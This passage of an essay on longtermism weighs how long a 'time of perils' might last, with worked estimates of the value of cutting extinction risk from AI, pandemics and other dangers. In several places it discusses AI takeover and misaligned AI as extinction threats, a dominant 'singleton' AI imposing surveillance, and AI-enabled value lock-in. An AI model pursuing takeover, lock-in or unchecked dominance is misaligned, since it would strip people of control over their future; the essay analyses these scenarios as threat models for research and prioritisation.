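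However, work on survival can be worth paying for even if the danger lasts for many centuries. The $250 billion biosecurity programme in the previous section costs $250 per year of life if the risk stays at 20% in every century. If the risk instead falls to 0.1% after two centuries, the cost is about $1.56. If it falls after ten centuries, the cost is about $9, and the programme beats the $100 benchmark as long as the dangerous period lasts no more than 22 centuries. A much shorter time of perils is enough to rule out astronomical benefits.

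As with the date of a single danger, a funder who is unsure how long the danger will last shouldn't use the average length. If the danger is equally likely to last two centuries or fifty, and the later risk is 0.1% per century, the 10% cut is worth about eight centuries on average. A funder who assumed the average length, 26 centuries, would calculate only 0.2 centuries.

### Does a higher risk still lower the value of survival?

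A higher risk in every century makes survival less valuable, while a higher risk in this century alone makes the same relative reduction more valuable. Both effects occur when the danger lasts for several centuries, because a higher risk gives the funder more to reduce but lowers the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries. The part of the formula that depends on reaching safety is largest when r, the risk per century, is 1/N, where N is the number of dangerous centuries. That is 50% if the danger lasts two centuries and 20% if it lasts five. Above that level, a higher estimate of the risk is a reason to value the same relative reduction less.

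If the danger lasts more than one century, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is always worth less when the level of risk is higher.

### Years instead of centuries

A century is too long a unit for a danger that might come and go within a decade or two. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán rebuilt the model in years and gave each year its own risk and its own value. The rest of the calculation works as it did for the water pipes.

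In the main worked example, the risk is 0.2229% a year for a century, which gives a one in five chance of not surviving it. (The text reads "surviving", but a footnote and the calculation show that "not surviving" is meant.) Afterwards the risk is 0.01% a year, and the universe ends after 10,000 years. Each year has the same value as the present one.

This world is expected to last about 5,116.5 more years if no one works to reduce the risk. Halving the risk for only the next five years raises that to 5,145.2 years, so the work is worth about 28.6 years of a world like ours.

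Most of this comes from a small change in the chance of survival. Halving the risk raises the chance of surviving the five years from 98.9% to 99.4%, a gain of about 0.55 percentage points. Anyone who survives them can expect roughly 5,170 more years, and 0.55% of that is about 28.6 years. If the risk stayed at 0.2229% a year forever, the same work would be worth only about 2.5 years.

The arbitrary end of the universe affects the value more than it seems to. According to a footnote, 10,000 years can be treated as infinite, but at a risk of 0.01% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting another 10,000 years. Removing the cut-off raises the value from 28.6 years to about 45.

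This later risk of 0.01% a year is about 1% a century. Thorstad's figures are per century, so it belongs in the top row of the earlier table, not the bottom one.

### Twenty possible futures

Muñoz Morán then combined four patterns of risk with five ways the value of a year could change, making twenty scenarios. The risk could stay constant, decline gradually, be high during one dangerous period, or be high during two. The value of a year could stay the same, grow in proportion to time, its square or its cube, or follow a logistic curve, growing very fast and then levelling off at a cap.

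The table gives the value of cutting the risk by one ten-thousandth of its size for five years. The unit is a year of the world as it was in 2023, when eight billion people had an average quality of life of about 0.85, where 1 is full health.

| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
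| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |
| One dangerous period | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |

Even with constant risk and constant value, the cut is worth about 3.4 million years of healthy life. If the danger passes, it is worth about 60 million.

If each year is worth the same, replacing a constant danger with a temporary one makes the work about 18 times as valuable. If the value of each year grows cubically, the work becomes more than 160,000 times as valuable, because the best years are in the distant future and a constant danger would almost certainly prevent humanity from reaching them. The difference is much smaller with logistic growth, where the world reaches its best years earlier.

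A funder who accepts the time of perils hypothesis still doesn't know how much survival is worth. In the row for one dangerous period, the benefit is about six million times larger if value grows cubically than if it stays constant. Assuming two dangerous periods instead of one changes the benefit far less.

The two-period scenarios reflect the idea that humanity may face several *great filters*, hurdles that a civilisation must clear to last. If advanced AI is the first, a later one might be hostile aliens or the death of the Sun. In these scenarios, adding a second period lowers the value of the five-year cut by 18–19%. That is roughly what one would expect from another danger with a one in five chance of killing everyone, since humanity would have a four in five chance of reaching the future beyond it. A time of perils that occasionally returns is therefore much better than one that never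 ends.

All twenty values are finite, but this depends on assuming that some minimum risk always remains. A commenter on the version published by Rethink Priorities objected that a permanent risk of 0.01% a year gives humanity less than a one in 10⁴³ chance of surviving another million years. In effect, this assumes that an advanced civilisation can't be long-lived. Someone whose civilisation had already lasted two million years would surely think it had a decent chance of reaching three million.

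Another comment cited a guess by Carl Shulman that the long-run risk might be one in a million per century. If the risk were 20% in each of the two dangerous centuries before that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would be worth about 16,000 centuries.

The risk that people should *expect* can also fall even if the true risk never changes. One example in the same discussion starts from complete ignorance, treating every constant risk per century between 0% and 100% as equally likely. The chance of extinction in the first century is one in two. Surviving is evidence that the risk is low, so the chance falls to one in three in the second century and about 1% by the hundredth. The starting assumption was chosen to keep the mathematics easy, but the example shows how a long future could be likely for those who survive, even if they do nothing to make the world safer.

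### How long a reduction lasts

In Muñoz Morán's model, the *persistence* of a measure is how many years it keeps the risk down. A law restricting the computing power available for AI might last five years, until a new government repeals it, while a space shield against asteroids might last thousands of years.

If the danger is temporary, making a reduction in risk last longer matters a great deal until the danger passes and much less afterwards. In the worked example, halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years, and halving it for the whole dangerous century is worth about 600 years. Keeping it halved for a second century adds only about 28 years, because the risk is already low by then.

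The twenty scenarios show the same pattern. With one dangerous period and constant value, extending a measure from 5 years to 50 makes it ten times as valuable, but extending it from 50 years to 500 only slightly more than doubles its value. A measure that lasts 2,000 years is worth more if a second dangerous period lies ahead, presumably because it is still working when the danger returns.

Muñoz Morán suspects that few measures will reduce risk for more than fifty years. Politics and technology change, and somebody else might eventually have taken the same measure. A measure that lasts ten years makes less difference if another group would have introduced it in year five.

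For AI, fifty years might be more than enough, but timing could matter more than length. The worked example spreads the danger evenly over the century, so a five-year measure prevents some of it no matter when it starts. But if the whole danger comes in year ten, when advanced AI arrives, a restriction that starts today and lapses in year five does nothing for survival unless it also delays AI's arrival or leaves people better prepared for it. A one-year restriction that covers year ten might be worth more than everything else a funder could do.

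### Does this favour AI over pandemics?

In the example with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1% per century, surviving this century is worth about 801 centuries. Reducing this century's total risk by one percentage point is therefore worth about eight centuries, whether a funder does it by preventing war, pandemics or AI-caused extinction. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, the same reduction would be worth a twentieth of a century.

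In this example, a short time of perils therefore makes all work that helps humanity survive it about 160 times as valuable, but it doesn't change which of that work is best. A longer future multiplies the benefits of both $100 million grants in the earlier comparison by the same amount, so with a 25% risk from AI, the pandemic grant is still nearly four times as good as the AI grant.

The hypothesis does change how survival work compares with other work. The water pipes provide almost the same benefits whether humanity's future lasts 5 centuries or 800, so the hypothesis doesn't reduce their value, but it makes it much easier for survival work to outweigh them.

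People who think AI is the most important danger often believe the time of perils will end because AI that shares human goals will protect humanity from the other dangers. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* (2023) lists 18 premises that a strong version of this view might need. One is that pandemics, nuclear war and other risks don't kill everyone before such an AI exists. On this view, preventing those disasters is part of getting through the time of perils.

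But the work would have to take effect in time. If AI will either kill everyone or end the threat of pandemics in 2040, preventing a pandemic in 2035 could save the whole future. A vaccine factory that opens in 2045 would add nothing to humanity's chance of survival, though it might look just as useful on a list of ways to reduce pandemic risk over the century.

AI work gains an advantage if it can affect whether the danger ends as well as whether people survive. Suppose there is a 20% risk of extinction this century. If humanity survives, there is an even chance that AI makes the world safe, with a later risk of 0.1% per century, and an even chance that the risk stays at 20% per century for ever. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds about five centuries to humanity's expected future. Raising the chance that AI makes the world safe by one point adds about eight. Pandemic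 work would probably do little to raise that chance. This favours AI work only if researchers know how to raise it, which the time of perils hypothesis doesn't imply.

### Making a long future better

A funder can also try to improve humanity's future rather than make its survival more likely. In a comment on *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill describes the value of humanity's future as its average value over time multiplied by its duration. He treats increasing the average and ensuring survival as separate ways to do good.

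Ord uses a similar picture in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a graph of how much value humanity produces at each moment. The area under the curve is the total value, and a change is worth the area between the old curve and the new one. Even a slight improvement can add an enormous amount of value if it lasts for a very long time.

Thorstad expects high extinction risk to lower the value of this work too, because nobody knows how long the improved future will last. But if the danger soon passes, the dangerous period reduces that value a lot and later risk reduces it very little. If extinction risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, the chance of reaching safety is 64%, and a benefit in the hundredth century from now keeps about 58% of its value. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, that benefit would keep about two ten-billionths of its value.

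If a funder could make every century of the safe future 1% better, that would be worth 0.01 × 0.64 × 999, or about 6.4 centuries. This is not far below the eight centuries gained by cutting this century's extinction risk by one percentage point. If the danger never passed, making every century after the second 1% better would be worth less than a thirtieth of a century.

Work on survival can also add only a limited amount of value, while work on the quality of the future may have no such limit. In the same example, removing all of this century's risk would add the value of about 160 centuries, while doubling the value of each safe century would add about 640. No funder could come close to doing either, but someone who thinks that most possible futures would fall well short of the best ones has a reason to work on more than survival.

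However, the improvement has to last. A reform that made life 1% better for fifty years would end before the safe period began and be worth at most half a percent of one century's value. Most reforms fade like this, as governments change and people forget why they wanted them.

Some changes might not fade. On the *value lock-in* view that MacAskill describes, people will invent a technology, most likely AI that surpasses humans, that lets whoever controls it preserve their values indefinitely. Improving people's values before then could affect life for millions of years. A campaign against cages might do more good by leading the people who control advanced AI to care about animals than by freeing hens over the next thirty years. This benefit is much harder to predict than the number of hens in cages, and it is worth nothing if AI kills everyone. After the transition, though, the risk of extinction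 would reduce its value very little.

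## Would surviving advanced AI end the danger?

Surviving this century is worth far more if extinction risk then falls for good. People who expect it to fall usually base this on AI. They think AI takeover is a risk only during the transition to advanced AI, and that AI sharing human goals would protect the survivors from other dangers.

In a 2022 comment reproduced in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, Carl Shulman wrote that the risk of existential catastrophe quite likely approaches zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He argued that aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, and that AI police systems could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. His other reasons depend on wealth and technology in general. Cheap detectors and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases, neutral countries could live through a nuclear winter, and small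 local factories could rebuild after a disaster.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, by Matthew Rendall, suggests that a benign "singleton", a single AI with no serious rivals, might neutralise the other risks. Carl Sagan, the astronomer Milan Ćirković and Elon Musk have put their hopes in space settlement, because humanity could survive the loss of one planet if people lived on several.

David Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass. In *High risk, low reward*, he points out that people who think extinction risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and that future technology will be more powerful still. Anyone who expects the risk to fall needs a reason to think people will learn to manage it.

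### Growing wiser

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord compares humanity as a whole to a child growing up, and hopes it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk by so much.

He considers whether uniting the world would reduce the risk enough. A country with 5% of the world's people that cared only about its own citizens would count extinction as a twentieth as bad as it really is. Uniting the world would therefore make survival at most twenty times as important to decision-makers, but the risk would have to fall two-hundredfold to go from 20% a century to 0.1%.

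This argument is weaker than it looks, because risk needn't fall in proportion to how concerned people are. If most of the danger came from countries racing to build AI, an agreement to stop racing might remove most of it. Thorstad's argument about patience is stronger. Some governments have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

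### Growing richer

In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an economic reason to expect the risk to fall. Rich people gain little from consuming more and have a lot to lose if everyone dies, so a society should spend a larger share of its income on safety as it grows richer. On this view, we live in a time of perils because our technology can already destroy us and we aren't yet rich enough to want to spend much on preventing that. Some economists expect pollution to follow a similar path, called an environmental Kuznets curve, in which it rises as a country industrialises and falls once the country can afford to clean up.

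In Aschenbrenner's model, some workers produce consumer goods, C, and the rest produce safety, H. The risk at any time is

risk = δ × Cᵋ ÷ Hᵝ,

where δ, ε and β are constants. If ε and β are both 1, doubling consumption while quadrupling safety halves the risk. Aschenbrenner proved that under some conditions the best policy gives humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years. The pleasure of extra consumption must fade quickly enough, and consumption mustn't raise the risk much faster than safety lowers it. Under less favourable conditions, catastrophe may be unavoidable in the end.

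The risk also has to keep falling. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every century, the yearly risks add up to 2 over all time, and the chance of never dying out is e⁻², or about 14%. If it levels off above zero, however low, humanity will certainly die out eventually.

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he objects that consumption isn't the main source of the danger. Engineered viruses and rogue AI become more dangerous as technology advances, regardless of how much people consume. Safety technology can be dangerous too. A device for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it, and Ord thinks developing one would be a mistake.

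Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, offer a new model that they believe answers Thorstad's criticism. Let A be the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume. Society consumes a share x of this and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous production methods. The yearly risk is now

risk = δ × Aᵅ × xᵝ,

where α is positive and β is greater than both α and 1. Better technology always raises the risk unless policy changes.

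Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and society devotes the whole gain to safety, x halves and consumption stays the same. The risk is multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it also halves. People could instead consume 41% more than before without raising the risk above its original level. A rich enough society will give up extra consumption for safety in this way, so the risk can rise and then fall even though each advance in technology raises it by itself.

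This answers the complaint about consumption, but the result still depends on β being larger than α, which means that giving up consumption lowers the risk faster than technology raises it. If β were smaller, the risk would grow even if people spent every gain from new technology on safety. Thorstad has asked what would justify expecting the risk to decline when technology drives the danger and is advancing rapidly. In the model, the risk declines because of good policy, but the effectiveness of that policy is an assumption.

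It also assumes that somebody can choose the best policy. A comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which is about the 2020 paper, reports Shulman's objection that the original model treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. The later model also has a single planner. In reality, each country bears only part of the harm from extinction and would like others to pay for preventing it.

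Wealth from advanced AI would arrive too late to pay for surviving AI's arrival, but it might pay for protection against later dangers. Stopping technological progress wouldn't make people safe either, because they would still have nuclear weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. In the 2024 version of the paper, they warn that the case for faster growth applies to speeding up all technology evenly, so it doesn't justify developing AI faster than the means to control it.

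### Moving into space

Settling other planets would help most against natural disasters, since an asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the risk from natural disasters at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century, out of a total risk of 1 in 6, so removing it entirely would lower the total from 16.67% to 16.66%.

Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop an AI able to conquer the Earth, and thinks people who could spread a deadly virus across one planet could probably get it to another. Settling other star systems would give better protection, because even a disaster travelling at the speed of light would take years to arrive. But Thorstad expects such settlement to take many millennia, which is too long if the time of perils is to be short. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies that nobody should be so confident about the limits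 of technology even a few centuries from now.

Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, suspects that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer", and defends space settlement as a candidate. Some settlements might deliberately cut themselves off from the rest, and only a few would have to survive for humanity to continue. Such isolation would be a good defence against a virus but a poor one against a hostile AI that could build spaceships. According to The Space Review, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* that settling space is itself an existential threat, in the same category as nuclear war.

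### Protection by AI

*High risk, low reward* mentions the argument from AI only in a footnote, calling it too difficult to address in one paper. In a comment on Harris's summary of the paper, one reader complained that it had set aside the main reason most people believe in the time of perils.

In an October 2025 interview for Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad argued that people who think AI could remove every other risk have to explain where it would get such power. He says their explanation is always some form of singularity, in which AI improves itself until it is vastly more intelligent than people. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because improvements get harder to find and growth runs into bottlenecks.

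Some of Shulman's reasons don't depend on a singularity. Cheap virus detectors and local factories would make people safer even if AI were only a useful research assistant. Anyone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone already believes it may become extremely powerful, so it would be odd for them to insist that an equally powerful AI on our side couldn't do much to protect us. Thorstad can be consistent here because he thinks the present risk is much lower than people claim.

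But protecting humanity is harder than destroying it, because a protective AI would have to succeed for thousands of centuries and a hostile one only once. According to David Bernard's report for Rethink Priorities, the protective AI would have to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, perhaps through surveillance that people would find intolerable. It would also have to keep its goals through every later version, stay out of the hands of terrorists, and deal with dangers that nobody has yet imagined. AI could create some of those dangers by speeding up arms races or bioengineering.

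Bernard cites *AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, which argues that a dominant aligned AI would probably withstand challenges from misaligned ones. Bernard considers this speculative. At present, the argument gives much stronger support to the claim that AI *could* end the danger than to the claim that it will.

### How many things have to go right?

Bernard was examining a very ambitious conclusion, that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly more valuable than other work because aligned AI will make the future safe. He divides the case for it into four claims:

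- Existential risk is high now, and people can reduce it.
- Aligned AI will bring the risk down to a very low level and keep it there.
- The future will then be very long, very large and good.
- Morality gives overwhelming weight to bringing that future about.

He divides these claims further into eighteen premises. All are controversial to some degree, so he thinks it is reasonable to give this version of the argument a low credence, perhaps below 1%. He doesn't defend a probability for each premise, but he illustrates that if each had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance of all eighteen being true would be about 1 in 260,000.

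Bernard acknowledges that this calculation is open to the *multiple-stage fallacy*, the mistake of splitting a claim into many steps and multiplying their probabilities as if each had to be true and none affected the others. The fallacy matters even more if the question is only whether the danger would end, because just five of his premises bear directly on that. Aligned AI must be able to deal with other existential risks, prevent misaligned AI and stay aligned. Bad actors must never control it, and no unforeseen danger may defeat it.

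| Chance that each premise is true | All eighteen | The five about lasting safety |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0004% | 3% |
| 75% | 0.6% | 24% |
| 90% | 15% | 59% |

Most of the other premises concern the present danger, the quality of future lives, and ethics, and some could be false without making later centuries more dangerous. For example, if aligned AI turns out to be easy to build, the present risk is lower than feared and the future is no worse.

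The table also treats the premises as independent. Bernard notes that an AI able to deal with other existential risks is more likely to be able to stop misaligned AI as well. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the first very powerful AI is both friendly and dominant. If it is, each of the five premises has a 95% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 5% chance. Each premise then has a 50% chance of being true overall, as in the table's first row, but the chance that all five are true is 39% instead of 3%.

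Developments other than AI could also end the danger. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of doing so, richer and better-run societies 3%, and space settlement 2%. If these outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is nearly 10%. Bernard says he assessed only the route through AI and that the others would add to the total. His figure of under 1% may be fair for the conclusion he was examining, but it is too low to use as the chance that extinction risk falls and stays low.

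### If nobody knows the long-run risk

*Extinction risk and longtermism* gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. When a commenter asked why the figure was 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%, Rendall said it was a subjective judgement, but he was fairly confident that 0.5% was too low.

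Even a rough figure like this changes the value of survival a great deal. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries if the risk falls from 20% to 0.01% a century after two centuries, but only a tenth of a century if it never falls. A funder who gives the safe future a 10% chance should value the cut at

0.10 × 160 + 0.90 × 0.1 ≈ 16 centuries.

With a 1% chance of safety, it is worth about 1.7 centuries, still seventeen times as much as if the danger were certain to continue. In both cases nearly all the value comes from the possibility of safety, so the funder's answer depends mainly on how likely safety is.

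The $250 billion biosecurity programme is a more practical test. It costs less than the benchmark of $100 per year of life if there is more than about a 0.75% chance that the risk per century falls from 20% to 0.1% after this century. Rendall's 5% is well above that threshold, while Bernard's "below 1%" could be on either side of it.

*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) examines whether the far future is too hard to influence predictably. According to a summary by the Global Priorities Institute, the paper compares spending $1 million on public health programmes in poor countries, which would provide 10,000 extra years of healthy life, with spending it on pandemic prevention research, which would make an existential catastrophe slightly less likely.

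The benefit of the research lasts until an *exogenous nullifying event* cancels it. This might be a later disaster that kills the people the research saved. It might also be a welcome event that would have repaired the loss anyway, such as a new intelligent species building a civilisation after our extinction.

If humanity spreads through space, so that the value of each year grows with roughly the cube of time, the research does more good as long as the chance of a nullifying event is below about 0.0135% a year, or 1.3% a century. Ng estimates the extinction rate at 0.01% a year, just under the threshold, but the Stern Review's 0.1% is well above it. The threshold would be far lower if people stayed on Earth.

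With cubic growth, the value of survival is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴, where r is the yearly rate, so dividing r by ten multiplies the value by 10,000. At Stern's rate of 0.1%, the research does about one three-thousandth as much good as the health programmes. At 0.001%, it does about 33,000 times as much. So even if a funder thinks Stern's rate is the most likely one, a one in 33,000 chance that the rate is 0.001% is enough to make the research roughly as good as the health programmes.

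Low-risk futures dominate the average in this way whenever value grows quickly. Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future mainly determine what we should do, looks robust if people simply maximise expected value. But Tarsney acknowledges that, on some plausible views of the world, the case rests heavily on minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs, known as "Pascalian" probabilities.

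### Small chances of vast value

Thorstad calls the appeal to such chances the "nontrivial probability gambit". In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), an essay on his blog Reflective Altruism, he complains that people assign a 1% probability to the time of perils hypothesis without offering new evidence, then rely on the size of the future to make the expected value large. Anybody can invent an unlikely future with enormous stakes, such as his example of a dictator named Carol who tortures every living being for a very long time. Most such stories must have tiny probabilities, because they can't all be true.

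He also thinks the time of perils hypothesis is more specific than it sounds. The versions behind the largest estimates assume that the risk is 10–20% this century, falls by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stays low for perhaps a million years. He sees no obvious reason to give this combination a 1% chance, or even a 0.001% chance.

Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises, replied that his figure of 1% was only an illustration of how expected value works. He argues that calling the evidence for the time of perils inconclusive doesn't show that the hypothesis has a negligible probability. He finds Shulman's case reasonably plausible and Carol's dictatorship far less so. He also objects that Thorstad treats his own low starting probability as the default and demands extensive argument from anyone who disagrees.

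The comparison with Carol seems unfair. Most people want humanity to survive, and some are working to make it safer, whereas nobody is working towards Carol's dictatorship. Thorstad's point about the risk staying low is much stronger. Suppose the risk falls to almost nothing after this century but returns to 20% in every tenth century, perhaps because someone invents a new weapon. Surviving this century is then worth about 50 centuries. That is ten times as much as if the risk were 20% every century, but only a two-hundredth as much as if it stayed at 0.01% a century.

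Thorstad's wider strategy is to make supporters of work on the far future "shed zeroes" from their estimates. If such work looks 10,000 times as good as the alternative, a 1% chance that the danger passes reduces this to 100 times. If the project also has only a one in ten chance of working as planned, and the ethical theory behind it has only a one in ten chance of being right, the advantage disappears. He thinks supporters can successfully appeal to a small probability once, but each further appeal makes the work less valuable.

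Some people reject the reasoning at an earlier stage. They think it is *fanatical* to give up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of a vast one, however large. Thorstad said in the interview that he hasn't settled his own view, because theories that avoid fanaticism have problems too. For instance, if the world's total value has an upper limit, adding any number of happy people to a world near that limit would do almost no good.

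Proposed thresholds for ignoring small probabilities vary widely. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel 1 in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 in 10¹⁶. The biosecurity programme would lower this century's extinction risk by 0.02 percentage points. If there is a 1% chance that lasting safety follows, the chance that the programme secures a long future is 2 in a million. That is small enough to ignore under Condorcet's threshold, but not under Borel's or Monton's.
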